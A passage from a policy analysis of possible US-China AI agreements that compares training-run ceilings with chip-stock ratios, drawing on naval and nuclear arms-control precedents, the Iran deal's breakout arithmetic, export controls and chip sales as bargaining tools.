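Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the authors estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years. An American government would therefore have to give the outcomes after a collapse nearly as much weight as the outcome if the deal held.

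### Political feasibility

Plan A's authors individually put its chance of happening at between 3% and 15%. Friedman thinks its main difficulty is political. The deal would attract Beijing by offering access to American methods, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

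Friedman also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. An American president cannot reorganise private laboratories and data centres alone, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. China can direct its industry more easily, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and to disclosing work linked to its military. Much of the inspection technology does not exist yet, and the scenario allows only about three years between early prototypes and nearly complete coverage. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. Data centres that an enemy can easily destroy might even encourage a first strike, because a government that expected to lose its own would have little reason to wait.

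In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator Zvi replies that treaties often contain concessions that seemed impossible until the parties signed. He does not consider Chinese data centres in Canada an especially hard part of the plan, as long as they are economically viable.

The AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi quotes, adds that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out only part of the plan. This makes Plan A more feasible but does not answer the objection about China. If governments adopted the publication rule without the rest, Chinese companies would get American methods, and the United States would gain no new way to stop a Chinese breakout.

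Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notifications, visits to declared civilian data centres and common tests for catastrophic capabilities. Scher and colleagues would also reach their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency. Such steps would reveal something about each country's AI programme without immediately changing its chip stock or limiting its models.

One proposal could also follow the other. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it could convince world leaders to stop AI development altogether. A halt in 2030 would leave the United States with ten times China's compute, while a halt in 2040, after a decade of Plan A, would leave it with less than twice as much.

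### Limiting chips instead of methods

Forethought's preferred variant, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories while methods slowly improve, would work much like a freeze on chip stocks. The American and Chinese shares would stay close to 80% and 8%, so the United States would keep its advantage without having to destroy anything.

The ban on new factories would hurt China more than the ban on new data centres, because China could not expand its small chip production. As its existing chips wore out, it would depend on foreign suppliers for many replacements.

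The effect on methods is harder to predict. If companies had to publish their research, as in Plan A, China would catch up in methods but not in chips. Forethought suggests safeguards against secret projects, such as tighter security and methods that need a lot of compute. These would instead favour the country with the larger legal stock of chips.

Forethought wants to keep open the option of allowing new chips later. If governments did so, they would have to decide how to divide the chips. Dividing them in the old proportions would keep the American advantage at 10 to 1, and China might refuse. If governments used Plan A's shares for 2040 instead, critics could again object that the agreement strengthens China.

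## What naval and nuclear treaties show about limiting units and totals

Governments have had to choose between limiting each unit and limiting the total for warships, nuclear weapons and enriched uranium. A ceiling on each training run resembles a limit on the size of each battleship or nuclear test, and a cap on a country's chip stock resembles a limit on its whole fleet or its number of missiles.

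### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan each felt obliged to match the battleships the others were building. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited both the size of each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) and each country's total tonnage. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Once the countries began replacing old ships, their total capital ship tonnage could not exceed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

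Most of this came from a plan that the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, presented on the first day. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains the speeches and the plan. Hughes based the shares on existing strength, including the finished portion of ships still under construction. He thought shares based on national needs would restart the race, because every country could find reasons to need more ships. The United States had already spent over $330 million on 15 unfinished capital ships, and he offered to scrap them all.

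| Country | Capital ships kept under the treaty | Tonnage kept | Tonnage given up in Hughes's first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 448,928 |

Japan objected to how Hughes counted naval strength. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes argued that existing strength, including unfinished ships, was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, so 60% was generous to Japan. The Japanese delegation counted only ships already in service and put the ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The dispute resembles the one over whether a chip baseline should include chips that companies have bought but not yet installed.

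The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage because it assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large. The American navy made a similar calculation and wanted Japan held to 60%. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, codebreakers had also learned during the negotiations that Japan would settle for less than its delegates were asking for.

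Japan accepted 60% in return for limits on fortifications. Article XIX stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or strengthening existing ones on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have had few places to refuel and repair. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes accepted the exchange because he expected Congress to refuse to fund the bases anyway.

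Money also mattered to Japan. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) quotes Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who warned that Japan could not keep up with further American building and that only the United States could lend it money. Japan's realistic alternative to the 60% limit was therefore a building race in which its share would probably have fallen. Military spending fell from 47.8% of Japanese government expenditure in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930.

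The treaty made exceptions for particular ships. Britain kept the Hood, which at 41,200 tons was well above the new limit. Japan kept the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and in return the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no national totals for cruisers, although US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had proposed them. The navies then competed to build cruisers, many of them close to the limit, and their governments met again in 1927 and 1930 to try to stop this. The lack of a total was not the only cause, since the end of battleship building also freed money and shipyards, but the same governments kept to their totals for battleships.

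The powers had no inspectors to check compliance and relied on exchanged information about new ships, naval attachés and spies. The treaty named each of the 50 capital ships that the three main powers kept, and a navy could hardly hide an extra one. Lying about a ship's size was much easier. Germany, which had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a separate agreement with Britain, declared the Bismarck at that figure, but the ship displaced more than 41,000 tons.

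### How the ratio contributed to Japan's withdrawal

The lower ratio angered part of the Japanese navy from the start. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, the leading opponent, regarded even 70% as a concession because he believed a sovereign country had a right to an equal fleet. Many Japanese also connected the ratio with racial discrimination, especially after the United States banned Japanese immigration in 1924. Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo told an American negotiator in 1934 that the ban was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a smoke screen.

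Yet Japan kept to the ratio for more than a decade, which suggests that resentment alone was not enough to make it leave. As late as 1928, most of the navy's leaders thought the treaty had benefited Japan. In 1930 Japan signed another treaty in London. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, this treaty again gave Japan 60% in heavy cruisers but about 70% in auxiliary ships as a whole. Crowds in Tokyo cheered the returning delegates.

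Oh argues that the Great Depression changed this by discrediting the politicians who had defended the treaties. Young naval officers and army cadets assassinated the prime minister in May 1932, and the navy then forced out many of its moderate senior officers. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, puts more weight on the navy's excessive influence over the government. The two explanations are compatible. Opponents of the treaty had a simple grievance, the unequal shares, and the political crisis gave them the power to act on it.

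By 1934 Japan was demanding the same maximum for every navy. It also rejected any treaty commitment to a level below that maximum, which Matsudaira called "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". On 29 December the Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, gave notice that Japan would leave the Washington treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* describes ending the ratio as a basic Japanese aim. The treaty required two years' notice, so it stayed in force until the end of 1936.

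### Limits on ships without totals

The next treaty dropped national totals because Japan would not accept a ratio and the United States and Britain would not accept parity. The United States, Britain and France signed it in London in March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* keeps the limit of 35,000 tons for battleships and sets limits of 23,000 tons for aircraft carriers and 2,000 tons for submarines. Each country could build any number of ships within those limits, but it had to tell the others each ship's size, guns and speed at least four months before starting construction.

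A treaty that limits the size of each ship but not the total tonnage favours the country with the most shipyards. The parties had agreed that a rival's building programme, however large, would not justify departing from their own building plans if all the rival's ships were within the limits. In July 1940 Congress authorised 1.325 million tons of new warships, more than four times Japan's entire battleship allowance under the Washington treaty. Japan had prepared for a building race by building fewer but much larger ships. In November 1937 it laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and it expected that American ships of that size would be too wide for the Panama Canal.

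A limit on individual units can hurt different countries in different fields. Limiting the size of battleships suited the United States, which could build more of them, and hindered Japan, which needed stronger ships to make up for having fewer. A per-run ceiling on AI training would hinder the United States more directly, but once China had reached the ceiling, the United States could use its surplus chips for additional runs, much as it could use its shipyards to build additional battleships.

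The 1936 treaty also shows how hard it is to keep a unit limit that an outsider ignores. It set a 14-inch limit on battleship guns on the condition that Japan and Italy also agreed. Japan refused, so the limit reverted to 16 inches. Any party could exceed the tonnage limit after three months of consultation if a country outside the treaty built larger ships. When Japan declined to disclose its plans in 1938, the three signatories raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

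### Nuclear tests and missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a pure unit limit in July 1974. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries also agreed to keep the number of tests to a minimum, but the treaty set no figure and did not limit their arsenals.

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests gave neither the United States nor the Soviet Union a clear advantage. Both had already tested larger warheads and could keep making them, so the limit mainly hindered new high-yield designs. A country that had not yet tested a large warhead would have lost far more. The limit only took effect at the end of March 1976, and in the preceding months the United States carried out several tests above 150 kilotons. A per-run ceiling with a future starting date would give AI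 companies a similar reason to carry out large training runs before it took effect.

Each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. But the hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted these waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a conversion based on American tests could make a Soviet explosion look two or three times as powerful as it was. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, partly based on such estimates. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. A protocol signed in 1990 let each country place sensors in the ground near the other's explosions for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after the two countries signed it.

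The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to limits on totals. An interim agreement in 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and limited missiles on submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites or conceal launchers from them. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but it did not restrict bombers or putting several warheads on one missile, and the United States led in both.

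The lower American number still caused resentment in Washington, as the lower ratio had in Tokyo. Congress asked that no future treaty give the United States a lower limit than the Soviet Union. The next agreement, SALT II in 1979, gave both countries the same limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, to fall later to 2,250. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely observed it for several years.

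The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, so warhead numbers continued to rise throughout the 1970s. The cruiser race had shown the opposite weakness, as a limit on each ship led countries to build more ships. SALT II therefore limited both the number of launchers and the warheads on each type of missile.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted by its rules. It also limited heavy missiles to 154, which favoured the United States because only the Soviet Union had any. The Soviet Union had to remove half of its 308. START relied on detailed declarations, short-notice inspections, shared data from missile tests and permanent monitoring at missile factories. Finke considers it perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI training. Either country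 could leave START with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. New START, its successor, reduced the notice to three months. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty has since expired.

### Why the Iran deal needed three limits

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 aimed directly at breakout time, which in this case meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that it was two to three months before the deal and would be at least a year under it. Iran agreed to three limits:

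- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations.
- It would keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, after having installed about 19,000 centrifuges in all.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The breakout formula has the same form as the one for a training run:

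breakout time = SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The enrichment work needed to make a bomb depends heavily on the starting material. Producing 25 kg of 90% uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 1,300 from uranium at 3.67%, and 260 from uranium at 20%. The limits on enrichment and stock leave more of this work to do, while the limit on centrifuges slows it down.

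The next table leaves out some of the limits to show what each one adds. It assumes that each centrifuge does 0.8 SWU a year and that, without the centrifuge limit, Iran would run 10,000 of them, about the number in operation before the deal. Without the stock limit, Iran would have plenty of partly enriched uranium. The calculation ignores the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

| Limits in force | Approximate breakout time |
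|---|---|
| Enrichment level only | 2 months |
| Enrichment level and centrifuges | 4 months |
| Enrichment level and stock | 6 months |
| Stock and centrifuges, with the stock enriched to 20% | 3 weeks |
| All three | 1 year |

The deal also restricted research on advanced centrifuges, because each one enriches uranium several times as fast as a first-generation machine. International inspectors monitored the enrichment plants, uranium supplies and centrifuge workshops. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure would settle the matter within 24 days, much less than the one-year breakout time.

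The Iran nuclear deal gave other countries more warning if Iran tried to build a bomb, while Iran got relief from sanctions and could continue enriching uranium. It lasted only until the United States left in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior American defence official, said Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

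### Where chips and models differ

The Iran deal is the closest of these precedents in one respect, because centrifuges, like AI chips, have both civilian and military uses. They make fuel for power stations as well as for bombs. Battleships and long-range missiles had no civilian use, so governments could limit them without disrupting the rest of the economy. Hughes's plan set no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial planes. Aircraft then did much to make battleships obsolete, and American carrier planes sank the battleship Yamato in 1945. An AI agreement that exempted ordinary commercial chips could likewise leave out the most important ones.

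Governments owned the warships and missiles that they agreed to scrap, and Iran's government ran its own enrichment programme, which made the limits on it easier to impose. Private companies own most AI chips, so the American government would have to force them to comply or buy the chips from them. The Iran deal also capped only Iran, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States and China each to restrict their own companies.

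Chips also wear out and become obsolete much faster than battleships. Under the 1936 treaty, a battleship counted as too old only after 26 years, so a navy could stop building for ten years and still have most of its fleet. If operators scrapped 15% of their remaining chips each year and bought none, only about a fifth would be left after ten years. The rules for replacing chips would therefore matter almost as much as the initial shares.

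The naval treaties also gave countries more time to respond. The battleship Yamato took four years to build, twice the notice period the Washington treaty required for withdrawal. The example training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take the United States about two months, so a notice period would help less for AI, and a secret breakout would leave inspectors much less time.

A bigger difference is that AI models are easy to copy. A navy that broke the limit on battleship size got one oversized ship, and a second took just as much steel and labour. A company that breaks a limit on single training runs can copy the finished model at almost no cost, and the number of copies it can run depends on its chips. Foreign observers could watch a navy sink or scrap an illegal ship, but inspectors could not be sure that a company had deleted every copy of a model.

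The ease of copying models also weakens the comparison with Iran's three limits. A per-run ceiling corresponds roughly to Iran's limit on enrichment, and a cap on chip stocks to its limit on centrifuges. Existing models resemble its stock of partly enriched uranium, because a developer can continue training them instead of starting again. But Iran could send its surplus uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A company can keep a copy of any model it hands over, so an AI agreement could not limit existing models with the same confidence.

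## Which design Washington and Beijing could each accept

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it expected to do worse in a building race. Washington and Beijing would likewise compare a limit on AI with what they expect to happen without one. China's prospects without a limit depend heavily on American export controls, which affect how many advanced chips it can buy or rent. The United States could tighten the controls if China refused a limit, or relax them if China agreed.

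### What the two governments have said and done

The American government has described its concerns about AI in general terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks for Trump and Xi to address, according to Mark Beall's Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither step limits training runs or chip stocks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to explore pacing, or slowing development so that safety work can keep up. It is unclear whether officials have discussed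 ceilings or chip ratios in private.

Meanwhile the United States has been trying to change the ratio of American to Chinese chips on its own. The November rule on chips rented abroad came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries from which chips are likely to reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Washington may have wanted leverage for the meeting, but the rule also followed a scandal over how Chinese customers obtained American chips, so domestic politics could explain the timing equally well.

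Chinese reactions to the idea of a slowdown have centred on chip export controls. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow down and on democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. It also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times described the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

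The Global Times also gathered comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". In the remarks that Stan quotes, neither the ministry nor the researchers addressed a ceiling on training runs or a ratio of chip stocks. They rejected a slowdown combined with export controls, and Beijing might respond differently if Washington offered a slowdown without the controls.

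Beall heard a more general objection in Beijing. When he mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade to build towards nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This was one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that some people in Beijing think a country that agrees to arms control with a stronger rival will gradually lose to it.

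### Four offers as Washington might see them

The comparison below is an inference from each country's interests, because neither government's public statements are this detailed. It uses training-run ceilings of 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP and the illustrative stocks of 20 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China. Under the narrowing ratio, the American cap stays at 20 million for five years while China's rises from 2 million to 4 million.

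| Offer | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| High per-run ceiling | Stops enlarging its models first, but keeps adding chips | Catches up in run size, but stays behind in chips |
| Low per-run ceiling | Gives up the larger models that its chips allow | Stops on the same day, with smaller existing models |
| Frozen ratio of 10 to 1 | Keeps its lead in chips but gives up growth | Stays at a tenth of the American stock |
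| Ratio narrowing to 5 to 1 | Gives up growth and half of its relative lead | Doubles its stock, if it can get the chips |

A high ceiling would cost American companies the least money, since they could keep building data centres and selling access to their models. The strategic drawback is that Chinese companies could catch up in the size of their training runs. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the United States can accept this kind of loss, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute rather than being a few months ahead in research. More chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) likewise argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities.

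Parrack's argument holds only while the United States leads in chips. Parrack says it could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls broke down. Washington would therefore have a strong reason to keep the export controls if the ceiling were high, and Chinese commentators object to those controls.

A low ceiling would be much harder for Washington to accept. American companies would have to stop training models anywhere near as large as those they already sell, and Chinese inspectors would see how they train the smaller ones. Washington would agree to this only if it feared runaway AI more than losing its lead.

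Under a frozen ratio the United States would keep ten times China's chips, and breakout times would stop shrinking. Officials who mainly worry about China should like this offer best. The cloud companies would probably like it least, because they would have to abandon planned construction worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under the narrowing ratio, Washington would give up both growth and part of its lead. China's breakout time would halve, while America's would stay the same. An American president would probably need something valuable in return, such as a low ceiling with strict inspections.

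### The same offers as Beijing might see them

A high limit on run size would demand little of China at first, because its largest run is probably still below the limit. Chinese leaders could also defend an equal limit at home more easily than an unequal ratio. The forum commenter alesziegler (*alesziegler's quick takes*) expects neither country to accept a subordinate position in AI, and therefore considers an equal ceiling on capabilities more likely than a deal that leaves China behind. But a limit on run size would still leave the United States with ten times as many chips as China.

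China's view of a low ceiling would depend on whether its leaders expected to win the race. If they thought they were losing, a ceiling would limit the damage by stopping both countries, although the United States would keep its larger existing models. If they expected cheap electricity and better methods to put China ahead, accepting the ceiling would mean giving up the chance to take the lead.

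A frozen ratio would put China's inferiority into a treaty. Beijing might still prefer this to no agreement if it expected its share of the world's chips to fall, but the inequality would be as visible as it was in the naval ratio that Japan eventually rejected.

The narrowing ratio looks better for China, but China would still have to obtain the chips. Adding 2 million H100e over five years means adding 400,000 a year. If operators also scrapped 15% of their chips each year, China would need between 700,000 and 950,000 new H100e annually, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese chipmakers had ever produced. Beijing would therefore probably demand access to chips or equipment along with the higher cap.

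### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling, a much tighter restriction of China's chip supply, to encourage a deal. China would slow its AI development, and in exchange the United States would not throttle its chip supply.

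This argument rules out a permanent freeze of the chip ratio. It fits a per-run ceiling better, because the largest run allowed would be the same size in both countries. But if Chinese leaders judge their position by total compute, a ceiling would still leave them far behind, and only a chip ratio that narrows over time would meet their objection. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning therefore supports a ceiling most clearly if both governments care mainly about who has the most capable model.

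Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much leverage the threat gives Washington. Strict enforcement would raise the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. With an American stock of 20 million H100e, China would have access to 1.7 million instead of 3.3 million, and its breakout time would be about 695 days instead of 347. By 2030 the effect would depend largely on Chinese chip production. Strict controls would reduce China's compute by about 70% if production stayed weak, but by about 40% if it grew strongly, so Chinese leaders who trust their chip industry should concede less to avoid throttling.

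The exchange also has a drawback for the United States. If China accepts a ceiling and Washington stops restricting its chip supply in return, China may have about twice as many chips as it would have had under strict controls. It could then train past the ceiling in half the time. The United States would in effect be accepting a lower ratio of American to Chinese chips in return for the ceiling, even if the agreement contained no terms on chips.

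### How China could answer the threat

China could retaliate against strict US export controls. In October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China paused its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls the exchange "freeze-for-freeze". Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* also highlights China's countermeasures in critical minerals. Rhodium Group thinks concern about such retaliation will probably help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls, which makes a US threat to impose them less credible.

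Evasion of American chip controls is another possible answer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100e, that is about 1.5 million H100e, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. This shows that the United States has enforced its rules poorly so far, and that China could lose a large supply of chips if enforcement improved. Nanos and colleagues expect further American legislation and say that the old status quo "is not coming back".

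China could also continue to replace American technology and wait. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. This seems to conflict with Rhodium's scenarios, in which strict controls have a large effect when Chinese production is weak. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, sees additional leverage in the servicing of Chinese chipmaking machines. China's new lithography tools are not ready for production, and American and allied companies are speeding up the tools' development by continuing to provide service. Withdrawing that service would affect future Chinese production, the most important unknown in Rhodium's estimates for 2030.

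Throttling might also make war more likely. The commenter alesziegler argues that chip controls reduce China's incentive to avoid military aggression. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, so a China that cannot buy them has less to lose from a conflict that stops their production. Nobody knows how much this would matter to Chinese leaders.

Finally, the threat of throttling gives Beijing a reason to agree only if Chinese leaders believe that the United States would stop once it had a deal.

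### The case for keeping the lead

In its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should extend their lead over China. By closing off smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with roughly 11 times China's compute. Anthropic's main reason is fear of what the Chinese Communist Party could do with the most advanced AI, including automated repression. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions.

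Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead. In its favourable scenario, that lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Goldstein and Salib would use such leverage to get a deal under which China is no longer in second place. Anthropic's paper does not propose trading the lead for anything, and only one of the four offers, a frozen ratio, comes close to its aims.

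Amodei kept this position when he later supported a slowdown. Under his September plan, AI companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with careful attention to verification. In November he repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while pursuing coordination with China. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*.

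The two positions are compatible if the purpose of the lead is to gain time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of about that length, which would let the United States slow down for much of that time even if China refused to. Rhodium Group describes the same logic, in which the United States can pace itself only if it also slows China down.

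They fit together less well as an offer to Beijing, because China would have to limit its own development and still face the export controls. A ceiling would at least let China catch up once the United States had reached it and stopped. Amodei prefers a limit on speed, which would keep China equally far behind in models, much as a frozen ratio preserves the American lead in chips.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has over China, so an agreement with China would be necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate a deal such as Plan A. The United States would resume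 development and try to slow China down only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

Goldstein and Salib would keep the threat ready during the negotiations, while Lifland would begin with a concession. The concession might make American intentions more believable, but it would also use up the lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader in about a year, so the talks would have to reach an agreement within that time.

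### Chip sales and other side payments

So far the United States has mostly traded its concessions on chips for money. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China if 15% of the revenue went to the Treasury. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump had first demanded 20%. In December he announced that American companies could sell more powerful chips for a 25% share, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (FDD, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment notes that Trump does not seem to have received anything from China in return. Selling licences for revenue leaves the United States with fewer to exchange for a limit on AI.

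It is also uncertain how much Beijing wants finished chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The Chinese government has been less eager. It has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps, and FDD says Beijing will reportedly limit purchases of some approved American chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the American hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

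China may care more about the means to make its own chips. Transformer reported in August 2025 that China was pressing the United States to lift controls on the advanced memory that AI chips need. Lifting them would be a larger concession than a shipment of finished chips, because a shortage of foreign memory is one of the main limits on Huawei's production.

The possible payments also differ in how much the United States could take back if China broke the agreement.

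| American concession | What China would get | What Washington could still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals in overseas data centres | Compute at once | Access to the chips, immediately |
| Finished chips | A larger stock at home | Future deliveries |
| Memory chips | More chips from Huawei | Future deliveries |
| Chipmaking equipment | Lasting production capacity | Spare parts and servicing |

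Rentals are the safest concession for Washington because China could not rely on those chips in a breakout. That also makes them worth the least to Beijing, and the November rule has just restricted them. Equipment would be worth the most to China, but Washington would have little left to withdraw once Chinese engineers could maintain the machines themselves.

Finished chips lie between these extremes, and the United States could control the resulting ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that export rules should focus on keeping America's total compute ahead rather than keeping each exported chip a generation behind. This is close to a stock ratio that Washington sets and enforces alone. An agreement could use a similar calculation to decide how many chips to sell in return for a ceiling.

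Selling the chips in instalments would lower the risk. American companies could raise China's stock from 2 million to 4 million H100e over five years by delivering a net 100,000 H100e, or about 40,000 B200s, every quarter. Each delivery would wait until inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to the ceiling. If China broke out after a year, it would have received 400,000 H100e and would not receive the remaining 1.6 million. Its breakout time would be 482 days instead of 579.
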